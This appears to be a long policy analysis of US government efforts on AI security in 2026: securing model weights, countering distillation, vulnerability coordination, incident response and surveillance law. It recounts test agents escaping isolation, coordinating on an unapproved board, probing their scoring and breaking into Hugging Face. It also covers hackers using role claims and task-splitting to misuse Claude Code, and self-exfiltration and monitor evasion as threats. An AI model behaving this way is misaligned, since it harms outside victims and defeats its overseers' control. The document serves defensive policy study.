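*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the review as a way to repair flaws before release, but the order wouldn't require Alder to repair anything if NSA found that Heron could break into most hospital networks. Hacking skill is also an unusual flaw, because the ability that lets Heron attack a hospital also lets the hospital find its own weak points. Removing it would make the model less useful to both attackers and hospitals.

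Alder might delay the launch, tighten its filters or limit the riskiest features to customers it has vetted. OpenAI's June delay shows that a company may agree to wait.

Most of the benefit would probably come from warning defenders. Trusted partners could use Heron to find and fix flaws in their own systems before the public gets access to it. The order also directs CISA to help organizations such as rural hospitals get covered models "where appropriate", and it creates a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. Because NSA's designation identifies a model that attackers would want, defenders should have that model early.

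Defenders lose their head start when another developer releases an equally capable model without review. Defense One reports that several developers have introduced models with abilities similar to those of Mythos since Anthropic announced it in April. Klare quotes a former Defense Department official who thinks China may be closer to its own version than many American policymakers hope. If somebody publishes the weights of such a model, attackers and defenders will get it on the same day.

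The encryption discoveries of late 2026 led NSA to hurry repairs, which shows that a finding can be useful even when nobody blocks a release. The government got its warning because the companies were willing to report bad news about their own models. That willingness also leads developers to join the testing program.

If Alder launched despite the finding, officials would have to look outside section 3 for a way to stop it. The export controls they used in June applied to foreign nationals. Anthropic took its models offline for everyone, but a company that could reliably tell foreign users from American ones might have kept its models available to the Americans.

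## Protecting model weights from foreign spies

The hacking tests, trusted partners and export controls all depend on the developer controlling who can use its model. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights of Heron, the imagined model from the testing example, could run the model on its own computers in January, before the launch, without Alder's filters and monitoring. It could also train away any refusals. Alder can fix a weakness in its public service within days, but the fix wouldn't reach the stolen copy.

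A thief also avoids most of the cost of a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Running the finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

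### How distillation differs from theft

A distillation attack copies a model's abilities without accessing its weights. The attacker opens accounts, sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attacks with millions of queries.

Securing the weights does not protect against an attacker who only needs the model's answers, which the company sells to anyone. But that attacker has to go through the company's filters, and the company can see the traffic and close the accounts.

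According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can sell something similar for less. He added that they can deliberately remove the safeguards. The public could therefore end up with a less capable model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

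News reports often don't distinguish between breaking into a network and misusing access to a model. The Washington Examiner wrote that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks, but Axios reported that the methods in the memo were proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which don't require breaking into a network.

### RAND's five security levels

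RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff from frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level for each group, consisting of the measures a company would need to stop it. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

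| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
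| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defense |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 can involve the same attacker. A leading state can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but it can commit its best people and tools to only a handful of operations. Which level an AI company needs depends on whether its weights are valuable enough to be a target of one of those few.

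In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. One reason is that some of the equipment did not exist. Another is that a company that plans its defenses from published cases will miss unpublished attack methods. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public.

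The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no defense would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The pessimists can cite several US intelligence agencies, which RAND counts among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

They also argued about limiting how fast data can leave the system. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in 27 minutes. If the hardware allows only 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes half a year:

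2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 185 days

That gives the company plenty of time to notice. But if a popular chatbot needs 1 gigabit per second to send answers to its customers, a thief who could take over the whole connection would have the weights in about four and a half hours. A speed limit is therefore much more useful for a model that only the company's own researchers use than for a public product.

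### Where the companies stand in 2026

The most recent assessments suggest that companies can meet the lower security levels but are still years from the highest, SL5. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements. Its acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The group wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

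The draft is meant to address an attacker as capable as 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Today's AI chips are not ready for such an attacker. Their makers generally don't promise protection against someone with physical access, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their defenses. New security features take years to design into a chip, so companies have to ask for them long before they need them.

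The draft mainly addresses a company that uses its models for internal research, on a network with no outside connections. A public chatbot can't run on such a network. RAND also made an exception to its isolation rule for models in public use, and called for more research on protecting them at SL5. More recently, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concluded that companies could already use proven technology to build very secure sites for running models. These sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so they would suit emergency services or the military better than a consumer app that changes every week.

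Starting with unreleased models may still make sense. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that these models will become attractive targets for Chinese theft and sabotage, and they are easier to isolate because they have no customers yet.

Research methods are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to cover them. According to the paper, better methods roughly halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A government that steals the latest methods can't use the company's model, but it can train its own with far fewer chips. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, which fill a file of several terabytes, because an employee can reveal a method in a short conversation.

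The 2026 assessment says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. It doesn't rate individual companies. The third level is more demanding but probably achievable within an ordinary company. The top two require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and communication, and might need government support. The 2024 assessment was similar in this respect.

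### What the June memorandum offers

The White House memorandum of June 5, known as NSPM-11, mostly covers the government's own use of AI. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products, make sure the systems work reliably and under government control, and hold commanders responsible for how they use them. Agencies must buy from several suppliers, plan high-security computing centers and write baseline security practices. Other clauses cover intelligence on foreign AI and ending contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

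Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed the memo for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. Nguyen, NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is looking for leverage over a technology it depends on but doesn't own. He sees contracts and security partnerships as the incentives for companies, and contract termination as the penalty.

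Section 4(c) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The NSA was to work through its AI security center. The section lists six kinds of help that a partnership "may include", so a company could join and receive only some of them.

Security firms sell reports about hacking groups, based largely on what they see in their customers' networks. NSA can intercept a foreign intelligence service's own communications, which gives it information no company can lawfully buy. It might learn that the service has chosen a particular laboratory as a target, or is trying to recruit one of its engineers, before anything unusual happens on the laboratory's network. The warning helps only if NSA can pass it to someone at the laboratory who is allowed to hear it and able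 to act on it.

**Joint red-teaming.** AI companies can hire excellent hackers, including former NSA employees, but those employees can't bring the agency's current tools or its knowledge of software flaws that the makers haven't discovered. An exercise with serving NSA operators could show whether a laboratory would withstand an attack that used them. The operators risk losing any technique they use in front of the company's staff, though, so they may hold back their best ones.

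**Personnel vetting.** RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job. A company can check criminal records, call references and interview an applicant's acquaintances. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting jobs into five levels, with deeper checks and closer monitoring for people nearer the weights. They call this the closest private companies can get to a government clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough. An intelligence agency can also check an applicant's name against its files and ask allied services, which could reveal secret meetings with a foreign intelligence officer that a commercial background check would miss.

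The memorandum refers to research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". One possible subject is the faint radio and electrical signals that computers give off, which a nearby listener can sometimes use to reconstruct data. The SL5 draft relies on government standards for shielding against this. A contractor can build a shielded room for any customer who can pay, but NSA is more likely to know which signals a foreign intelligence service can currently detect from outside it.

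Companies can buy fences, cameras and guards for their data centers. But they are less likely than intelligence agencies to find out that an equipment supplier secretly works with a foreign intelligence service, and they can't call on soldiers if a state attacks the building. DiMolfetta notes that data centers have become more attractive targets during periods of geopolitical tension. The agencies also have long experience with secure buildings. The SL5 draft takes its construction rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets.

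NSA could offer AI laboratories and their suppliers the free services it gives defense contractors, such as blocking connections to internet addresses that hackers are known to use. NSA's version can draw on secret intelligence, but a large AI company can already buy something similar, so the offer would probably help a laboratory's small suppliers more than the laboratory itself.

The offers to share intelligence and help with vetting look the most valuable, because they rely on information that only a government can lawfully collect. They also require the company to trust the agency with a lot of information about its staff and weaknesses.

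### What the agencies have delivered

NSA has published several guides to AI security with other agencies at home and abroad. One from November 2023, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and others, covers developing, deploying and operating AI systems. A May 2025 guide covers protecting the data that companies use to train and run AI, and a December 2025 guide covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control machinery.

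Any company can use these guides for free, but foreign intelligence services can read them too, so NSA can't put its most sensitive knowledge in them. The guides are probably most useful at the lower security levels, where the main problem is getting everyone to follow good practice.

The partnerships under section 4(c) were due by October 3, 2026. Neither the agencies nor the companies appear to have announced one, and it is unclear whether any exist. An agency and a company might prefer to keep a security partnership quiet, since announcing it would tell spies where to expect stronger defenses. NSA's deputy director described talks with AI developers in August, but he was discussing the voluntary testing program, according to ExecutiveGov. The Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies in May, but those put the companies' models on the military's classified networks,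 according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. They don't protect the companies' own data centers.

The government has been more visible on distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of it. Lawfare reported that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese laboratories, and that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company looking at one account at a time might not notice the attack.

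The White House followed with the Kratsios memo in April and said it would share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

On September 8, NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies said these companies had been using distillation to extract capabilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation a core part of several companies' strategy and said it had narrowed the gap with American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence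 advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the advisory listed the models each company had targeted.

The advisory also explained how the companies hid. They spread their requests across the developers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers. Some of the resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations", sell access to users in countries where the American companies don't offer it. The agencies recommended three responses:

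- watch for unusual accounts, such as a cheap subscription with the traffic of a large business
- subtly change the answers to suspected distillers, so that they are less useful for training
- share information between AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers

The first and third are sensible, and the government is well placed to organize the third among competitors. The second would harm customers whom the system flags by mistake. They would get worse answers and might never find out, because they wouldn't see a refusal as they would with the nuclear filter. In both cases, the harm depends on the false-alarm rate.

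The AI companies had noticed the attacks before the advisory came out, and they would have seen much of the traffic in their logs. The agencies probably contributed most by connecting activity across companies and assessing the Chinese government's role, which no single developer could do well. The advisory may make distillation more expensive, but it doesn't force the six companies to stop. Several of them also publish their models' weights, so whatever they learn from an American model can spread to anyone.

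### Objections to closer protection

Strict vetting could drive away foreign-born researchers, though nobody knows how many. In a well-known case from 1950, the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, because it suspected him of communist ties. It kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile program.

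Supporters of vetting can reply that only a few people need the strictest checks. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, though others thought that was unnecessary or unrealistic. A company can also look for foreign pressure and suspicious contacts without excluding anyone because of their nationality. The government is less flexible, since it normally grants clearances only to citizens, and the export controls in June barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The memorandum offers help with "personnel vetting" but doesn't specify whom the agencies would check or what would disqualify them.

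This reply is weaker for research methods, because many more employees know them. At the top levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. A researcher who accepts keeping the weights in a locked room may still object to being told which conferences she can attend, and if she quits, she leaves with her knowledge of the methods.

Secure sites also slow research down. Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, and every program would have to be tested and digitally signed before it could run there. This would affect safety researchers too, because studying a model's inner workings requires direct access to its weights. Training a model across several sites might become impossible, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between them on encrypted disks.

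Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by letting most experiments run outside the most restricted area. Their six-month plan would also let a company build the facilities now and delay the strictest rules until it has a model that needs them. This approach seems best because the value of secrecy varies so much between models. Several developers matched the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within months, so protecting a model like that from a top-priority state operation would gain little time. Protecting a model that can automate AI research might be worth a good deal of inconvenience.

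The last objection is that a well-guarded model can still be dangerous. It may help a customer plan an attack, or it may break into another company's systems during a test. The memorandum defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and a chatbot can be secure in all three respects and still be harmful.

The safeguards on a public model only work on copies that the company controls. Some of the defenses against foreign spies could also help against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's network. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat and expect the defenses against it and against foreign states to overlap heavily, since a limit on outgoing data slows down both equally. Their draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically to stop a model from copying itself out.

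## Help with misuse, software flaws and incidents after release

Even if a company protects its model's weights perfectly, it can still sell access to a spy. After release, the developer can see how customers use the model, which intelligence agencies mostly cannot, but the agencies may know more about who some of those customers are.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing defenses, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic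 estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

Anthropic itself detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out how far the campaign reached, closed accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities. It did not publish a start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the hackers had been working before it detected them. Some security researchers complained that the company's report left out technical details, such as server addresses, that other defenders could have searched for on their own networks.

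The NSA might have helped Anthropic notice GTG-1002's misuse of Claude sooner. The agency tracks Chinese hacking groups and might have known which servers GTG-1002 rented, which email addresses it used or whom it planned to attack. Anthropic could have compared those details with its account records. The conversations were weak evidence by themselves, because real security testers ask Claude for much the same help.

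An invented example shows how much a tip can add. Suppose that a million accounts use a programming agent and ten of them belong to a hostile group. At the rates used earlier for the nuclear filter, 95% detection and 1% false alarms, only about one flag in a thousand is real. Now suppose a tip about rented servers narrows the search to 2,000 accounts, including all ten hostile ones:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 0.01 × 1,990) ≈ 32%

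About a third of the flags are now real, and there are only about 30 to check.

A tip has to arrive quickly, because hackers can replace a rented server within days. But if the company closes an account an hour after it opens, the hackers will wonder how they were caught, so NSA may withhold its best information. One solution is for the company to watch the account and close it only after the hackers do something that would look suspicious even without the tip.

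Closing accounts also doesn't stop a group from switching to an open-weight model, which no company can monitor.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Hackers often need a flaw in the target's software, whichever AI model they use. The June 2026 executive order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate their search for such flaws. The secretary had to consult the national cyber director, NSA and CISA.

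The administration launched the clearinghouse on July 14, 12 days late, and named it Gold Eagle. A senior official told reporters that it would keep companies from wasting effort on the same flaws, and that engineers from government and industry would sort, prioritize and fix them. The White House declined to name the companies taking part (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

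In August, CISA and the Treasury launched the software for handling reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a narrower job than the one officials had promised in July. Together with what normally follows, the process looks like this:

1. Someone uses an AI model to find a flaw and submits a report.
2. Gold Eagle checks whether the report is valid and whether somebody has already sent the same one.
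3. A report that meets CISA's standards opens a case in VINCE, the existing platform through which CISA coordinates with the software's maker before the flaw becomes public.
4. The maker writes a patch.
5. Everyone who uses the software installs it.

The August software handles the second step and passes cases to the third. The order also covers distributing patches, but Gold Eagle coordinates companies and can't require them to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

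It isn't entirely clear who runs Gold Eagle. CyberScoop reported at the launch that the Treasury would manage it with help from CISA and the Defense Department, while SC Media reported that the administration had not said who would oversee daily operations. CISA probably does much of the work, since valid reports end up in its system.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

AI models are finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 100 in a normal month, and credited AI for the volume, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

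That same month OpenAI used an unreleased model to scan the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. A November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the model found 2,300 possible flaws, of which OpenAI could reproduce 1,700. For 948 of them, the model produced a working attack that turned limited access to a computer into full control. The scan cost about $1.2 million. During the ten days it ran, other contributors patched more than 100 similar flaws and publicly discussed about 300 more.

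Those figures are a good reason to check reports centrally. OpenAI couldn't reproduce about a quarter of its own candidates, and several groups were evidently searching the same code at once. Jay Gazlay, who manages software flaws at CISA, said in late October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to sort them. Checking 200,000 cases at an hour each would take one person about 100 years of full-time work.

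Deciding which flaws to ignore may be even more useful. "Most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," Gazlay said, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He wants proof that attackers can exploit a flaw before he tells anyone to fix it. By late October, Microsoft had more than 4,000 catalogued flaws for the year, while CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its public list of those known to be exploited. That is less than 1%, although the list can't include flaws that attackers are exploiting undetected.

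NSA could help fill that gap. It may learn, before the first victim notices anything, that a foreign intelligence service is preparing to use a flaw. A warning could get that flaw prioritized without revealing the source. But the agency also has an interest in keeping some flaws secret for its own hacking.

CISA has more power over federal agencies than over companies. On June 10 it ordered civilian agencies to rank flaws by four factors: whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls this the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies to follow the executive order. A private hospital can use the same ranking but isn't required to.

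Even a simple patch can take a long time to reach users. An Anthropic employee reported a serious flaw in Linux that attackers could use over the internet without logging in. Kernel developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on October 31 Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable. One researcher found about 2.1 million servers that were potentially reachable and saw signs that others were already looking for them. Even if Gold Eagle had told everyone about the flaw on the first day, the suppliers would still have had to prepare and test their own updates.

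An opinion article in CyberScoop warned before the launch that the clearinghouse could find more problems than it solved unless the government designed it around patching. That criticism still seems right, because volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on, and a faster stream of reports doesn't give them more time. The order only told the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programs could fund better detection of flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges Congress to pay for repairs to open-source software and for help to small businesses and local utilities.

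A database of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers. In November, hackers got into systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were also breached around the same time, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. Nobody has publicly linked these breaches to Gold Eagle, but a software company might reasonably ask how the Treasury protects flaw reports before sending it any.

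There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House (2026) announced in July that it had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws, but the government does not appear to have published how many have been fixed. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, though the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. CISA could settle some of these doubts without helping attackers by publishing the number of reports it receives, the share that are duplicates and the typical time to a patch.

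### Ten practices for agents that act against instructions

An AI agent can also find a software flaw during a test and use it to get out of the test environment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), released on October 16, contains ten voluntary practices for such cases. They are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

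The guidance counts a case as a control incident only if nobody instructed the agent to act as it did. If an outsider uses a hidden message to trick an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the case doesn't count. The guidance also defines near misses so that companies can report them.

| Stage | Practice | What companies should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents as little access as possible and be ready to stop them quickly |
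| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Hold drills and assess the risks before starting |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define what each agent may do, then watch its reasoning, actions and network traffic |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from the logs and try to fool the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Save the model, its logs and the actions it tried to take |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel any stolen passwords |
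| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild from a clean copy and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell victims and share timelines and transcripts with them |
| Report | 9. Government | Make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily send details to CAISSI and NSA's center |
| Report | 10. The public | Share information about the incident publicly |

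Most of this is ordinary network defense, but some is specific to AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyer's guide to the practices, advises companies to have people check the key facts and to use models from a different family for a second check. A model related to the one under investigation might make the same mistakes.

Recovery is also different when an incident happens during training. A company that penalizes an agent only when a monitor catches it may teach the agent to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that don't reinforce the bad behavior or make it harder to detect, but they don't offer a proven method.

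According to the lawyer's guide, these voluntary practices will probably become a standard for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. If so, a victim's lawyer could ask why a developer had ignored them.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 20, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them, according to the technical report it published in August.

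METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The practices came out three months later, so OpenAI could not have followed them in July. Given what happened, the advice on isolation and monitoring looks the most useful. The agencies tell companies to expect agents to find mistakes in the companies' controls, and to watch for activity outside the agents' intended limits. A good monitor could have noticed tens of thousands of messages on an unapproved board. A shutdown on July 20 could prevent further attacks, but it came too late to stop the intrusion into Hugging Face, which had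 ended a week earlier.

The reporting advice fits this case less well because it works best when the developer discovers an incident and warns the victim. Here, the victim found the intruder first. The agencies do recommend that developers set up channels for outside reports, but a victim has to know which developer to contact.

At that point, CISA could ask all the major developers to check their logs against the victim's evidence, and NSA could check whether the intrusion matched a foreign group it was already following. The public accounts do not show when OpenAI or Hugging Face told either agency, so outsiders cannot judge how much time these steps would have saved.

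An executive at the security company Mitiga makes a related complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The executive counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outsider. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. Mitiga stands to gain if companies worry about this, but the delays the executive cites are a real problem. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach of the country's Medicare portal after 84 days.

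The executive's best suggestion is for victims to rely on their own records. An agent may be able to tamper with logs on the developer's side, but it can't easily change the logs of a system it has only visited. Victims' logs could also settle disputes over whether a developer's account is complete.

NIST is still working on broader advice and plans to update its main guide to computer incidents, possibly with separate parts for attacks on AI systems and for harm that AI systems cause. Participants at its May workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

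### Why the company has to do the monitoring

The NSA would probably notice groups like GTG-1002 sooner if it could read every chatbot conversation. The main legal barrier is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable government searches. To read someone's private messages, officials generally need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence against that person.

The warrant requirement has an old exception for information people give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court let police collect, without a warrant, the numbers a man had dialed, because he had shared them with the telephone company. Courts have since narrowed this exception. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that police need a warrant to read stored email, and the Supreme Court extended similar protection to long-term phone location records in 2018. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on chatbot conversations.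 These can reveal as much as email, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A program that searched all of them without warrants would therefore be hard to defend.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't stop private companies from inspecting their own services. But if officials direct a company to search on their behalf, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. Anthropic's nuclear filter is fairly safe from that finding because the company chose to build it and decides what to do with the results. An order to scan every conversation for phrases supplied by NSA, and to report the matches, would be much more likely to fail in court.

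The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), passed in 1978, governs much of the spying that agencies do inside the United States. To target an American's communications there, the government normally has to show a special court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 and has renewed several times, lets the government require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The court instead reviews the general rules for this collection each year. The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans or anyone in the United States.

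A GTG-1002 hacker working in China could be a lawful target under that section. The developer would have to count as a communications provider, which seems likely since Congress widened the definition in 2024, though no public ruling has settled it. NSA would also have to identify the hacker's account before asking for its contents, so the law is more useful for investigating a known suspect than for finding an unknown one. Identifying the hacker is harder if they connect through an American server or a stolen American account, because the agency has to work out who is actually using it.

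Agencies surveilling a foreigner often also collect information about Americans. Minimization rules limit how much of it an agency may keep and share. Analysts normally leave an American's name out of a report unless readers need it to understand the intelligence, and they have to delete material they don't need after a set time. A hacker's chatbot account could contain a lot of information about Americans, such as stolen emails pasted in for Claude to sort. Civil liberties groups object that the government has searched Section 702 data for Americans' names without a warrant, and chatbot conversations would give it more to search.

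The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars the providers it covers from volunteering customers' messages to the government, but they may do so in an emergency that threatens someone's life or when necessary to protect their own service. Lawyers haven't settled how the law applies to chatbots. Sharing a hacker's server addresses usually carries less legal risk for a developer than sharing the hacker's conversations. Records from an internal test are easier to share, because the AI agents' messages to one another don't belong to any customer.

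The company would be the better monitor even if these laws didn't exist. It already holds the conversations, payment records and history of each account, and it can cut off a user within seconds. NSA would need a live copy of all this data and would still have to ask the company to act. But each company sees only its own customers and may hesitate to act against those who pay well. Warnings from an agency can make up for some of these weaknesses.

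## The conflict between attacking and defending computer systems

To warn a company about a flaw in its software, NSA has to give up a chance to use it. For example, NSA's hackers might find an unknown flaw in Windows that would let them into a Russian ministry, but would also let Russian hackers into an American hospital that runs the same software. If NSA tells Microsoft, the repair protects both. If it keeps quiet, it can read the ministry's files until somebody else finds the flaw, but the hospital stays exposed without knowing it.

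Hackers use the term "zero-day" for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The conflict between attack and defense was milder when the Soviet military built its own cipher machines, since breaking them put no American at risk. Today a foreign ministry and an American hospital often buy the same products, so a flaw left unfixed to spy on the ministry also endangers the hospital. Two cases show what can go wrong when agencies put attack ahead of defense.

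### A weakened standard for random numbers

Encryption keys have to be random so that attackers can't guess them. In June 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points follow rules for addition and multiplication. The generator holds a secret number, *s*. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the result. Then it multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number. Someone who sees the output can't work backward to *s*. But suppose that the person who chose the points made P equal to *d* × Q and kept the number *d*:

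*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*d* × Q) = *s* × P

An attacker who multiplies the output by *d* therefore gets the generator's next secret number and can predict all its later output, including keys. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that such a number could exist. NIST kept the method in the standard anyway. In September 2013 newspapers reported that NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. That month NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it dropped the method the following year. Reuters reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied weakening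 its products on purpose, and NSA has never confirmed that it kept *d*.

Someone else exploited the same design in 2012. Intruders altered the software in firewalls made by Juniper, an American company, and replaced Q with a point of their own, which could have let them decrypt traffic that customers thought was private. Juniper disclosed the tampering in December 2015.

### A stolen hacking tool

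EternalBlue was an NSA exploit, a program that took advantage of a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and one compared the results to fishing with dynamite.

The NSA lost control of an exploit for Microsoft software and warned the company, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On May 12 WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands money, used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 English hospital trusts, which led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a Russian military attack called NotPetya used the same exploit, and the White House later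 put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

In NSA's defense, the patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and anyone who had installed it was safe from this exploit. But an earlier warning would have given people years instead of weeks to install it. The public also cannot compare the damage with what NSA learned in those five years, which may have been very valuable.

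### How the government decides whether to report a flaw

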